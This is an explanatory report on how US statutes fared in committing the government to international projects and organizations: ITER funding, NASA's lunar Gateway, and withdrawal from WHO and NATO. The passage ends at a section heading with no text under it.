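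In January 2008 Raymond Orbach, the department's under secretary for science, wrote to ITER's director general to explain what the United States could still do. Fusion Power Associates' *USDOE Reacts to ITER Funding Cuts* (2008) reproduces the letter. The department would keep its ITER office open, leave its seconded staff in France and go on attending meetings. But it would defer that year's cash payment, postpone some design work and not begin buying the components that took longest to make. Congress provided $124 million the following year.

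Section 972 did not require appropriators to fund ITER, so it did not help ITER's supporters in this dispute. The lack of organized opposition did not help much either, because ITER was a large new budget item in a year when negotiators needed large savings.

### Five Senate proposals to stop funding

Opposition developed as costs rose. Senate appropriators proposed ending ITER funding in every annual bill from fiscal 2014 to 2018. The main critics were Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, and Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, who led the subcommittee that funds the Energy Department.

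In 2013 the department had told Congress that it would spend no more than $225 million a year on ITER, but not how much it would spend in total or when the payments would end. The subcommittee removed the money because of these omissions, according to Physics Today's *Senate budget proposal removes all funding for ITER* (2013). Congress still provided $199.5 million for fiscal 2014. The next four attempts to remove the money went as follows.

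| Fiscal year | Senate appropriators | House bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $75 million to close out contracts, with an order to withdraw | $225 million | $150 million |
| 2016 | Nothing | $150 million | $115 million |
| 2017 | Nothing | $125 million | $50 million, plus up to $50 million if the department asked appropriators to let it shift funds |
| 2018 | Nothing | $63 million | $122 million |

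Alexander argued in 2014 that leaving ITER would save $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion, depending on which of the department's estimates was right, according to *Senate panel orders US withdrawal from ITER* (Kramer, 2014). Both senators also cited an outside review that had found serious management failures at ITER. Feinstein later described the cut as necessary to pay for research in American laboratories and universities.

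Jobs did not protect ITER as they had protected the station. The American ITER office is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Alexander's state. But Oak Ridge also wanted a major addition to its neutron research facility, and Alexander named that addition, faster supercomputers, and an upgraded X-ray source in Illinois among the projects he considered more important than ITER.

The proposals to withdraw failed mainly because the House wanted to stay. Its appropriators were also alarmed by ITER's management, but in 2014 they added $75 million to the administration's request and blamed low American funding for further delay. That year's Senate bill never reached the floor. Negotiators from the two chambers settled their differences and dropped the order to withdraw, according to Kramer's *US will stay in ITER* (2014).

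The exit terms were a second obstacle. Under the agreement, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), no member could give notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for ten years, in October 2017, and the host could not withdraw at all. A departing member would still owe its share of construction costs. Alexander's savings therefore depended on the United States leaving much of what it owed unpaid.

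In its fiscal 2016 spending law, Congress asked the Department of Energy to recommend whether the United States should stay in ITER. *DOE Recommends US Stay in ITER* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz recommended staying through fiscal 2018 and then reassessing. The department warned that leaving could cost more than $2 billion, and that refusing to pay would make the United States look unreliable to partners in other projects. A National Academies committee later also recommended staying, calling ITER the most cost-effective way for American researchers to gain experience with a burning plasma at power-plant scale.

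Section 972 did little to keep the United States in ITER. It permitted participation but didn't require it, so an order to withdraw would not have contradicted it. The ITER agreement's exit terms did more because they made withdrawal expensive.

The critics did hold funding down. By 2016 the department expected to need $275 million for fiscal 2018, more than twice what it received. An ITER spokesperson said in AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* (2018) that the United States paid no cash to ITER in fiscal 2016 or 2017 and owed $65 million for those two years. Its hardware contribution for 2017 was also about $50 million short. The American office laid off 17 subcontractors and rearranged its work so that late components would not delay the reactor. The spokesperson said the other members with the same 9% share were meeting their commitments.

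### The replacement text of 2020

In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress replaced the ITER part of section 972. The new wording, in the U.S. Code's *Fusion energy sciences program* (2020), reflects that the United States was by then a member and had unpaid bills.

| | 2005 text | 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The Secretary "may negotiate" an agreement | "There is authorized" participation in construction and operations under the existing agreement |
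| Duty to perform | None | The Director of the Office of Science "shall coordinate and carry out" American responsibilities |
| Construction money | No listed sums, and a ban on spending until the waiting periods ended | Listed sums for each year |
| Other science programmes | A report on how to avoid cutting them | Nothing |
| Oversight | Four documents before construction | One report on ITER's schedule, due within a year |

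The most useful addition was the order that the Director carry out the country's ITER responsibilities. A president who wanted to stop work on ITER while appropriations remained available would now have to explain why the Director was not doing so. But the order sets no minimum for hardware or cash and does not forbid withdrawal under the agreement's terms.

The listed sums "shall be made available", but only "out of funds authorized to be appropriated", so they are recommendations rather than binding minimums.

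The original schedule listed $374 million for fiscal 2021 and $281 million a year for 2022 to 2025. In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act replaced the $281 million line with higher sums for 2023 to 2027, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. The current text on FindLaw therefore has no figure for 2022. The $281 million was still in force when Congress passed the fiscal 2022 appropriation in March 2022, so it is the right figure to compare with that appropriation.

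The department's budget request for fiscal 2027 still cites section 972(c)(5)(C) as the authority for American participation. That clause required a report on how to spare other science programmes, and Congress had removed it more than five years earlier.

### Authorized and enacted sums, fiscal 2021 to 2027

The requests and appropriations below come from the Department of Energy's 2027 document, its *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, and newsletters by Fusion Power Associates. A dash means these sources have no request figure for that year. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

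| Fiscal year | Authorized | Requested | Enacted | Shortfall against authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 374.0 | – | 242.0 | 132.0 |
| 2022 | 281.0 (deleted later that year) | – | 242.0 | 39.0 |
| 2023 | 379.7 | 240.0 | 242.0 | 137.7 |
| 2024 | 419.25 | – | 240.0 | 179.25 |
| 2025 | 415.0 | 225.0 | 200.0 | 215.0 |
| 2026 | 370.5 | 77.5 | 170.684 | 199.816 |
| 2027 | 411.078 | 77.5 | Not final | – |

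From 2021 to 2026, the shortfall comes to $902.8 million, or $863.8 million without 2022. Congress appropriated about 60% of what it had authorized. Both amounts in the first row, $374 million authorized and $242 million appropriated, come from a single statute, because the Energy Act of 2020 was one division of that year's large spending law.

The higher amounts authorized in 2022 had no visible effect on annual appropriations, which stayed at $242 million in fiscal 2023 and then fell. Appropriators and the Biden administration shared responsibility. The administration supported fusion research and, for fiscal 2024, requested roughly what the 2022 law had recommended for the whole fusion programme, but its ITER requests for 2023 and 2025 were less than two-thirds of the authorized amounts.

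The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 directly appropriated $256 million for ITER outside the annual bills, with $190 million for hardware and $66 million for cash contributions. This was more than any annual appropriation in the table. Counting it reduces the six-year shortfall to $646.8 million.

The second Trump administration proposed a much deeper cut. For fiscal 2026 it requested $77.5 million, with no cash for ITER, while it reassessed the project's place in American fusion strategy. Congress provided more than twice that amount. The administration requested the same amount again for 2027, and the White House Office of Management and Budget described ITER as "overbudget" and proposed to redirect the savings to domestic fusion technologies.

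### Deliveries and unpaid cash

The damage from the shortfall is harder to measure than its size. By 2022 the United States was "somewhat behind" on its obligations to ITER, according to Fusion Power Associates, and the House Science Committee wanted to raise annual funding to $325 million. Congress had reserved at least $60 million of that year's appropriation for cash contributions, which stopped the department from spending all of it on American contracts.

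Cash seems the easiest part to postpone. Hardware money goes largely to American companies and laboratories, while cash pays for ITER's staff, assembly work and other shared costs in France. The department's schedule shows $56 million in cash contributions for fiscal 2025 and none for 2026 or 2027. It leaves $703 million, more than half of the total American cash contribution to construction, for later years. These are planned payments and do not show how much is overdue. Still, planning no cash payments for two years is in some tension with the Director's duty to carry out American responsibilities.

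The United States has continued to deliver hardware. Its largest component is the central solenoid, a stack of magnets at the centre of the reactor. By the end of fiscal 2025 it had delivered five of the solenoid's seven modules, including a spare, and all of the supporting structure. The department had planned to deliver two modules that year but delivered one and moved the final two to fiscal 2026, a delay it did not attribute to funding.

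A backlog of work under contract and ITER's own delays have probably softened the effect on deliveries. By the end of fiscal 2024 the department had obligated about $515 million in regular ITER appropriations that had not yet turned into costs, so contractors could keep working for some time after a cut. The pandemic, manufacturing defects and delays with novel components led ITER's managers to propose a new schedule in June 2024, under which commissioning starts after 2033. American components are less likely to hold up the reactor on that schedule than on the earlier one.

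The authorized sums are also an imperfect guide to what the project needs. The department expects to finish its hardware early in fiscal 2040, at a total cost of $6.5 billion. Congress had provided about $3.3 billion by fiscal 2026, including money from the Inflation Reduction Act. Providing the remaining $3.2 billion by the end of 2039 would take about $250 million a year, well below the $411 million authorized for 2027 but well above recent appropriations. Payments would run until 2045 at the 2026 funding level, and until 2068 at the level the administration requested for 2027.

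### After fiscal 2027

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 energy bill in April 2026. It would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, compared with the $7.14 billion requested, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. An increase for the office does not guarantee one for ITER, as the 2008 negotiations showed for the fusion budget. By early December Congress had not passed a final bill, and the department was operating under the stopgap.

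The listed sums for ITER end with fiscal 2027, on September 30, 2027. The authorization to participate and the order to the Director have no end date, so American membership would not lapse at that point, and Congress could keep appropriating money without authorizing new sums. Supporters would then lose an official target to cite in budget negotiations, though appropriators have never come close to meeting it.

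Several fusion bills introduced in the House and Senate would write the Energy Department's separate Office of Fusion, created in November 2025, into law so that it outlasts the present administration (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). Establishing the office by statute would not by itself renew the sums authorized for ITER, and it would not stop a future administration from favouring domestic projects over the one in France.

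## The lunar Gateway: $2.6 billion in law, paused within nine months

ITER's authorizing laws recommended funding that appropriators often did not provide. In July 2025 Congress avoided that problem for another international project, the lunar Gateway, by appropriating $2.6 billion for it directly and requiring NASA to commit at least $750 million for each of three years. NASA paused the project less than nine months later, on March 24, 2026, although Congress had not changed the law. The senator responsible for the Gateway clause welcomed the Moon base that NASA wanted to build instead.

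Gateway was to be a small space station orbiting the Moon. Astronauts would travel there in NASA's Orion capsule and board a lander for the trip to the surface. NASA was building the first two parts: the Power and Propulsion Element, a solar-powered spacecraft that would propel the station, and the Habitation and Logistics Outpost (HALO), the station's first living quarters. Other governments had agreed to supply most of the rest.

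| Partner | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Europe | I-Hab, a second living module; Lunar View, for cargo and refuelling; Lunar Link, a communications system |
| Canada | Canadarm3, a robotic arm |
| Japan | Life-support equipment, batteries and cargo deliveries |
| United Arab Emirates | An airlock |

Canada's contract for the arm alone was worth C$1 billion, about US$715 million, according to The Space Review's *Budget cuts and the fraying of international partnerships* (2025). The European Space Agency (ESA) had an agreement with NASA for three astronaut flights to Gateway. The project was also meant to keep the space station partners, except Russia, working together after that station closed.

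### The request to cancel and the law that followed

In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cancel Gateway. It requested $304.2 million for fiscal 2026, down from the $854.5 million NASA had budgeted for fiscal 2024, then $212.9 million for 2027 and nothing after that. The administration also wanted to retire Orion and the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's large Moon rocket, after the third Artemis mission.

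Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, used that summer's reconciliation bill to keep all three. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget legislation with a simple majority. The committee's summary of its text called Gateway "critical" for a sustained human presence at the Moon, according to *Senate Committee Wants to Keep Gateway, SLS and Orion*.

The bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking a tie, and the House 218 to 214. Every Democrat voted against it. President Trump signed it on July 4, although its NASA provisions contradicted his own budget request. *Trump Megabill Includes Billions for Artemis, ISS, Moving A Space Shuttle* noted at the time that it was not publicly known whether Cruz and the White House had agreed that the projects would go ahead. The votes are weak evidence of how much support Gateway had, because it was a tiny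 part of a law on taxes and spending across the government.

The NASA money is in Public Law 119-21, in U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 40005* (2025). It totals $9.995 billion.

| Purpose | Amount | Minimum or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SLS rockets for Artemis IV and V | $4.1 billion | At least $1.025 billion for each of fiscal 2026 to 2029 |
| Gateway | $2.6 billion | At least $750 million for each of fiscal 2026 to 2028 |
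| International Space Station | $1.25 billion | At least $250 million for each of fiscal 2025 to 2029 |
| NASA centres, and moving a flown spacecraft to a new display | $1 billion | Named sums for five sites by the end of fiscal 2026 |
| Mars communications orbiter | $700 million | Obligate by the end of fiscal 2026; delivery by December 31, 2028 |
| Vehicle to bring down the International Space Station | $325 million | General deadline only |
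| Orion | $20 million | Obligate by the end of fiscal 2026 |

In general, NASA must obligate half of the total by September 30, 2028, and all of it a year later. The money stays available until September 30, 2032, so the White House could not make it expire by withholding it for the last few weeks of a fiscal year.

### What the Gateway clause required

The clause combined a mandatory appropriation with a spending floor, two of the strongest forms of commitment available to Congress. It also defined Gateway as the programme that NASA called by that name on the day the law took effect, so NASA could not comply by later giving the name to a different project.

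They then tied the programme to the 2022 NASA law's description of an "outpost in orbit around the Moon", which the U.S. Code reproduces in *Vision for space exploration*. That law directs the Administrator to ensure that NASA's Moon to Mars programme includes activities that establish such an outpost. Crews must be able to live in it periodically and use it as a staging point for trips to the surface.

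NASA probably needs a new law before it can spend the $2.6 billion on a base on the Moon's surface, because the 2025 clause specifies an outpost in orbit. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes the law as restricting some of its money to particular activities within a programme. NASA could argue otherwise, because the money's stated purpose is to meet the requirements of section 20302(a) of Title 51. That section calls for a sustained human presence "in cis-lunar space or on the Moon" (cislunar space is the region between the Earth and the Moon, including lunar orbit). A surface base alone would satisfy that section, but the 2025 clause also specifies how NASA must meet it.

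The administration seems to have accepted this, at least in the White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027*, which refers to working "with the Congress to repurpose Gateway funding". Foust (2026) also reported in *NASA halts work on Gateway to develop a lunar base* that the shift would need congressional approval.

More importantly, the clause required NASA to commit money to Gateway but set no date for finishing or launching it, whereas the paragraph on the Mars orbiter in the same section sets a delivery date. The clause also didn't mention the partners, forbid NASA to stop work, or require it to consult them before stopping.

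### The pause

Jared Isaacman, who became NASA Administrator in December 2025, announced at an event called Ignition that NASA would pause Gateway "in its current form" and spend $20 billion over seven years on a base near the Moon's south pole. He avoided the word "cancelled" and said NASA could return to the idea of an orbital outpost.

NASA's other decisions made a return unlikely. It reassigned the Power and Propulsion Element to a nuclear-powered spacecraft it wants to launch to Mars in late 2028, as The Space Review's *Igniting a new vision for NASA* (2026) describes. In April it ordered HALO's contractor, Northrop Grumman, to stop work, and began studying whether the module could be used on the lunar surface. The word "pause" may nonetheless have been legally useful, because it let NASA say that the programme named in the law still existed.

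The fiscal 2027 request, published on April 3, took a similar approach. It removed Gateway from NASA's regular budget but asked to use $750 million of the Gateway money from the 2025 law, exactly the minimum for that year. According to the House Science Committee, the programme would become a foundation for the Moon base. That purpose would not match the law's definition of Gateway. Isaacman told Congress that he intended to redirect the money to surface projects, and Payload's *Isaacman Continues to Defend Budget Cuts to Congress* noted that he might need Congress's permission.

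### How Congress responded

On the day of the announcement, Cruz posted that he looked forward to working with NASA to make a Moon base a reality, but he did not mention Gateway (*NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan*, 2026). Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate subcommittee that funds NASA, was also supportive.

Cruz's committee had begun to shift its attention away from Gateway before the pause. In September 2025, Cruz was still promoting the budget law's NASA provisions at a hearing on the space race with China. But the authorization bill that the committee approved on March 4, 2026, almost three weeks before Ignition, directed NASA to build a Moon base "as soon as practicable". The bill mentioned Gateway once, in a request for a status update within 60 days of enactment, The Spokesman-Review reported.

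Cruz's wider aim was to keep American astronauts ahead of China's, and NASA expected to establish a Moon base sooner without Gateway. Although Cruz had sponsored the clause protecting Gateway, he accepted the base as another way to reach that aim when NASA offered it.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had changed the definition or allowed NASA to use the money for something else. Neither the authorization bill nor any of the annual spending bills for fiscal 2027 had passed.

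The Government Accountability Office does not appear to have ruled on the pause either. *NASA* (2026), GAO's July review of NASA's major projects, describes the decision and the management problems it may cause, but makes no finding on whether it was lawful. GAO could still examine whether NASA is improperly withholding the funds. NASA would probably argue that it delayed spending while it reconsidered a troubled project. That argument is easier to make because the funds do not expire until 2032, so no money has yet been lost.

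### Where the money has gone

The White House budget office released the $2.6 billion to NASA before the pause, but the public record does not show how much NASA has spent, or on what. OpenOMB's *Exploration*, a copy of the budget office's instructions to NASA, lists $1.1 billion for Gateway in fiscal 2026. The remaining $1.5 billion appears to be split equally between 2027 and 2028, which is consistent with the floor.

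Congress wrote that at least $750 million "shall be obligated" for fiscal 2026. In its instructions, the budget office wrote instead that $750 million "is available for obligation" by the end of that year, which sounds more like permission than a duty. The instructions cannot amend the statute, but they may influence how officials treat the minimum.

The budget office carried the whole Gateway amount into the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2025, so NASA had apparently committed none of it by then. NASA had about six months before the pause to put the money into Gateway contracts. It probably broke the law if it had not obligated $750 million for Gateway by the end of the fiscal year on September 30, 2026, but it has published no figure that would show whether it did. As of April 20, it had not released its spending plan for the year.

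Some of the money may have gone to the Moon base. On the day of the pause, Isaacman said NASA would shift funds from Gateway (Bloomberg Government, *NASA's Isaacman Says Agency Confident It Has Funds for Moon Base*, 2026). Two months later, the agency announced almost $1 billion for the first Moon base missions (Spaceflight Now, *NASA outlines nearly $1 billion investment into initial Moon Base missions*, 2026). It is unclear whether any of that came from the Gateway appropriation.

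### The case for stopping

Gateway was years late, and there were good reasons to doubt it would be ready when NASA needed it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (June 2026) provides the most detailed evidence and traces the HALO contract as follows.

| Date | Contract | Value | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Fixed price | $1.3 billion | May 2025 |
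| September 2024 | NASA pays costs plus a performance fee | $1.8 billion | October 2026 |
| April 2026 | Stop-work order | $1.9 billion | July 2028, on the contractor's estimate |

In 2025 a subcontractor found corrosion throughout HALO's main structure, which pushed the module's estimated delivery back six months. The inspector general's office projected that HALO would not have arrived until July 2031. NASA would then have needed to join it to the Power and Propulsion Element and launch the pair on a journey of about ten months, so Gateway could have begun operating in 2032 at the earliest.

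NASA had first wanted to use Gateway for a landing in 2024. By the time of the pause, it planned two landings in 2028, and China was aiming for 2030. SpaceX and Blue Origin, which were building the landers, did not want to use Gateway's orbit. In April, Isaacman told a House hearing that the only two habitable modules delivered so far were both corroded, Aerospace America reported. The second was presumably Europe's I-Hab.

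The projection for HALO is uncertain because it uses about a year and a half of schedule data and assumes that past delays would have continued. The office did not interview NASA officials, and it did not have enough data to project a final cost. It also found that NASA had caused some of the trouble by buying the module before settling Gateway's requirements. At one point NASA was working towards a launch date that it had less than a 1% chance of meeting, according to its own analyses.

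The findings are a strong argument that Congress should have reconsidered the project, but they do not give NASA authority to do so alone. The administration could have asked Congress to cancel the $2.6 billion or amend the definition before it ordered contractors to stop. Cruz and Moran were both sympathetic to the new plan, so the request might well have succeeded.

### What the partners were left with

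The partners had little warning. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said five days before Ignition that NASA had not yet briefed him on its plans. ESA had published a new outline of Gateway that month. Isaacman described a policy of "no surprises", but some foreign officials said privately that the announcements had surprised them.

Their public reactions were restrained. The Emirati space centre supported the new approach. Aschbacher told AFP on April 1 that he would have to negotiate with Isaacman over using the three Gateway seats for surface missions and what Europe would need to provide in return. Hardware is harder to exchange than seats because equipment designed for an orbiting station may not suit a base on the surface.

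ESA's Council, which represents its member governments, met on June 16 and 17. According to ESA (2026), the Council agreed to hold a meeting of ministers in Italy in December to define a European exploration roadmap. It also let ESA start negotiating with possible partners and providers for an astronaut mission of about a month. None of the published decisions concerned Gateway.

ESA managers explained their plans for the hardware at a later briefing, reported in European Spaceflight's *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency's Gateway Contributions*. Work on I-Hab would continue up to its critical design review, the last big check before full manufacturing, and ESA would then decide whether the module had another use. Work on Lunar View would slow down while ESA preserved the technology most useful for deep space. Lunar Link might become part of Moonlight, a planned European network of communications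 and navigation satellites around the Moon.

Europe was therefore still paying to develop equipment for a station that NASA had stopped building. ESA's ministers might not resolve this at their interim meeting in December, because interim meetings normally set strategy and leave funding to the full ministerial meetings. The 2025 law gave the partners no role in the decision and no compensation. The broader section on lunar exploration only authorizes the Administrator to pursue "appropriate international collaborations".

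### The dropped rocket upgrades

NASA dropped the SLS upgrades in early 2026 as part of the same reorganisation, despite earlier orders from Congress. They too were late and over budget. In 2017 NASA added $962 million to Boeing's contract for the new upper stage, with delivery due in March 2021. By March 2026, when NASA told Boeing to stop, the value of that work had reached almost $2 billion and the contract no longer had a delivery date. The cost of a larger launch tower for the upgraded rocket had risen from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion.

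As with Gateway, the Senate commerce committee followed NASA's lead and left the upgrades out of its 2026 bill. The laws requiring the upgrades were weaker than the Gateway clause because they set no spending floor, but the result was much the same.

The standard SLS did better. In 2025 the administration proposed retiring it after Artemis III, and Congress responded with the $4.1 billion for two more rockets. NASA now plans to fly them, and its fiscal 2027 budget uses that year's $1.025 billion minimum as Congress intended. Isaacman told senators that the 2025 law had provided "the resources to be committed to this platform through Artemis V", according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Praises Artemis II Success, Secures NTP Funding Commitment*.

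The two funding floors were in neighbouring paragraphs of the same law and had almost the same wording. NASA needed the rocket to reach the Moon by 2028 and had no replacement ready, but it could land astronauts without Gateway. The money probably helped to keep the rocket flying for two more missions, but it could not secure NASA's support for a station that no longer fitted its plans.

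## Laws that restrict leaving: the World Health Organization and NATO

The Gateway law required NASA to spend money on a project but did not forbid it to stop work. Congress has occasionally passed laws that directly restrict leaving an international organization. When the United States joined the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, in 1948, Congress required the country to give a year's notice and pay certain dues if it left. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from withdrawing the country from NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, without the approval of the Senate or of Congress as a whole.

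In January 2026 the Trump administration declared that the United States had left WHO. It had given the required year's notice but had not paid what the country owed. The United States was still in NATO in early December 2026, and there was no sign that a court had ruled on the 2023 law.

### The exit clause of 1948

WHO's constitution contains no procedure for leaving. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, quotes a report in which Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said the drafters left one out because they wanted every country to belong.

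Congress wanted the United States to be able to leave the World Health Organization (WHO). It authorized President Truman to accept membership through a joint resolution, which has the same force as any other statute, and he signed it on June 14, 1948. Section 4, as published on govinfo, the government's official publications site, reserves the right to leave "on a one-year notice", provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". According to Just Security's *The US Cannot Withdraw from the WHO Without First Paying Its Dues*, the clause came from the Senate, where Arthur Vandenberg chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. WHO's other members accepted these terms, and the United States became the only member with a recognized right to leave.

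The wording leaves several gaps. It reserves the right to "the United States" without specifying whether the president can exercise it alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* pointed out in 2020. It does not specify which fiscal year is "current" if a government gives notice in one year and leaves in the next. It also sets no deadline for payment and no penalty for nonpayment.

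Even full compliance with the 1948 clause would protect only a small part of WHO's income. Assessed contributions, the dues each member owes, cover less than 20% of the budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Health Organization (WHO)*. Most of the rest comes from voluntary contributions, and the clause probably does not oblige the United States to keep making them.

### The notices of 2020 and 2025

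President Trump suspended funding for WHO in April 2020 and gave formal notice of withdrawal that July. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* questioned whether the suspension was compatible with the duty to pay, and whether the president could decide to leave without Congress. Neither question was resolved. The withdrawal would have taken effect in July 2021, but President Biden retracted the notice on his first day in office that January.

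Trump signed a new withdrawal order on January 20, 2025, hours after returning to office. The order also paused American funding and recalled government staff working with WHO. The withdrawal notice took effect on January 22, 2026, and the administration announced that day that the withdrawal was complete. The administration accused WHO of delaying its response to Covid-19 and of failing to reform afterwards. WHO defended its handling of the pandemic.

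The one-year notice requirement kept the United States in WHO after 2020 because the president lost an election before the period ended. It made little difference in 2025, when the period began on the first day of a four-year term. A notice period gives partners time to prepare, but it protects membership only if a new government takes office or the current one reverses its decision before the period ends.

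### The unpaid $260.6 million

The United States met the notice condition but not the payment condition. It owed $130.3 million for 2024, which the Biden administration had not paid before leaving office, and another $130.3 million for 2025.

How much of this the 1948 clause covers depends on what "current fiscal year" means. If it means the year the government gave notice, the clause covers the 2025 dues. WHO budgets for two years at a time, so if it means the 2024–25 budget period, the clause would cover the whole $260.6 million. If it means the year the withdrawal took effect, the clause covers the 2026 dues. The government had paid none of these dues when it left, so it did not comply under any of the three readings.

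A separate dispute is whether the United States could leave without paying. Just Security argues that payment is a condition of leaving, so the United States remains a member until it pays. The wording supports this view, because the proviso directly qualifies the right to withdraw. But the proviso does not include the word "before", and a government lawyer could read it as creating a debt that survives the departure. In a joint statement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained that WHO had not approved the withdrawal and was claiming compensation. The first reading seems better, but the United States had a legal duty to pay under either.

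Tedros took a similar position to Just Security's, telling member governments that they did not have to accept the withdrawal while the dues were unpaid. The governments showed little interest in a confrontation. When WHO's 34-member executive board met in February 2026, Israel was the only board member to comment on the American departure, and its ambassador said there was no reason to discuss it further. The board took no position, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). China, which was not on the board, objected that members could not "enter or exit at their will".

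That May, the United States missed the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, for the first time, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. The Assembly suspended American voting rights for its 2027 meeting because of the unpaid dues, a penalty unlikely to trouble a government that had stopped attending. WHO describes the withdrawal notification as "pending consideration" by its governing bodies. Until they settle the matter, more American dues could accumulate on WHO's books, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*.

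Nobody in the United States was much better placed to enforce the clause. A plaintiff would have to overcome the rules on standing and the Supreme Court's 2025 order on withheld foreign aid. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that anyone had won an order for payment.

Argentina's case suggests that the reserved right itself also mattered little. Argentina had never reserved a right to leave, but it announced in early 2025 that it was leaving too. It relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which it interpreted as allowing departure on reasonable notice when a treaty has no exit procedure, as Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn’t Exist* explains. Tedros advised members to reject the withdrawal. In May the Assembly took note of the announcement and resolved that no further action was "desirable" for the time being, according to Health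 Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina’s Withdrawal*. The Assembly thereby avoided setting a formal precedent, though Argentina did not return.

In an earlier case, the Soviet Union and six allied governments announced their withdrawal in 1949 and 1950. All had returned by 1956, and WHO accepted a symbolic payment for the years they had missed. This precedent gives WHO a reason not to press the United States too hard, since a future American government may want to rejoin. A country considering withdrawal can also expect lenient terms if it later decides to return.

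WHO bore the immediate cost. It planned to cut about a quarter of its regular workforce by June 2026, and in January it still had a $1 billion gap in its 2026–27 budget. The unpaid American dues equaled about a quarter of that gap. WHO lost much more in future American support, which the 1948 clause did not protect.

### Withdrawal from 66 other bodies

On January 7, 2026, two weeks before the WHO withdrawal took effect, Trump directed federal agencies to leave 66 other international bodies, 31 of them in the United Nations system. For the UN bodies, the directive defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed, since many had no separate membership to give up.

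Some had a basis in American law. In 1970 Congress had authorized membership of ICCROM, an intergovernmental centre in Rome that works on conserving cultural property. In 1992 the Senate had approved the United Nations climate convention, also on the list. But authorization to join does not normally oblige the country to stay. The WHO resolution went somewhat further by setting terms for leaving, and the NATO law went further still.

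### What the NATO law requires

Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and then-Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, sponsored the NATO provision, which the Senate adopted by 65 votes to 28 in July 2023. The main motive was Trump's possible return to the White House, according to Marine Corps Times' *With eyes on Trump, Senate votes to make NATO withdrawal harder* (2023). The provision became section 1250A of the annual defence authorization act for fiscal 2024. When President Biden signed the act, he objected on constitutional grounds to several other parts, but not to this one.

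The table follows the text in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

| Part | Requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Bar on leaving | The president "shall not suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an Act | It does not set a minimum level of participation |
| (b) Ban on funds | No federal money may support, "directly or indirectly", an official's decision to leave without the same approval | Sending a notice costs very little |
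| (c) Consultation and notice | The president must consult the two foreign affairs committees, then notify them in writing at least 180 days before acting | A president who ignores the bar may also ignore the notice |
| (d) Other treaties | Nothing in the section implies that a president may leave other Senate-approved treaties alone | It does not prohibit such departures either |

The two routes to approval differ in difficulty. The first requires 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators are present. The second requires a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. A president who wanted to leave and had enough support in Congress would probably choose an ordinary Act, perhaps as part of a larger bill.

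Leaving NATO would require salaried officials to draft the notice, negotiate the departure and close American offices there. The ban on funds covers all of this work because it uses appropriated money. The ban also applies to a decision by "any United States Government official", so a president could not avoid it by leaving the formal step to the Secretary of State.

Under Article 13 of the treaty, a member leaves one year after giving notice to the United States government, which keeps the treaty's official records and informs the other members. A president who gave Congress 180 days' warning before sending that notice would therefore need about eighteen months to withdraw.

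An earlier version of the bill, passed by the Senate, would have let either chamber authorize its lawyers, by resolution, to sue over an unlawful withdrawal or to join someone else's case. House and Senate negotiators removed that provision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). The enacted law therefore forbids withdrawal without specifying who may sue to prevent it.

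### Threats to leave in 2026

The law came closest to being tested in April 2026, when Trump told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO because its members had not helped the United States reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) recounts that some observers expected him to announce a withdrawal in a televised address that night, but that he did not. There was no sign by early December that he had given formal notice.

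Two House members, Democrat Jimmy Panetta and Republican Joe Wilson, introduced another bill, the NATO Shield Act, on September 24. It would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and to report on the legal basis, strategic reasons and likely consequences. Any step towards withdrawal would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*.

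Section 1250A already prohibits withdrawal without approval, so the bill mainly adds this automatic end date. The date would fall well within the treaty's one-year notice period, leaving time to retract the notice before membership lapsed, but a president who rejected Congress's authority might refuse to retract it. As of early December, there was no sign that either chamber had passed the bill.

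### Whether Congress can stop a president

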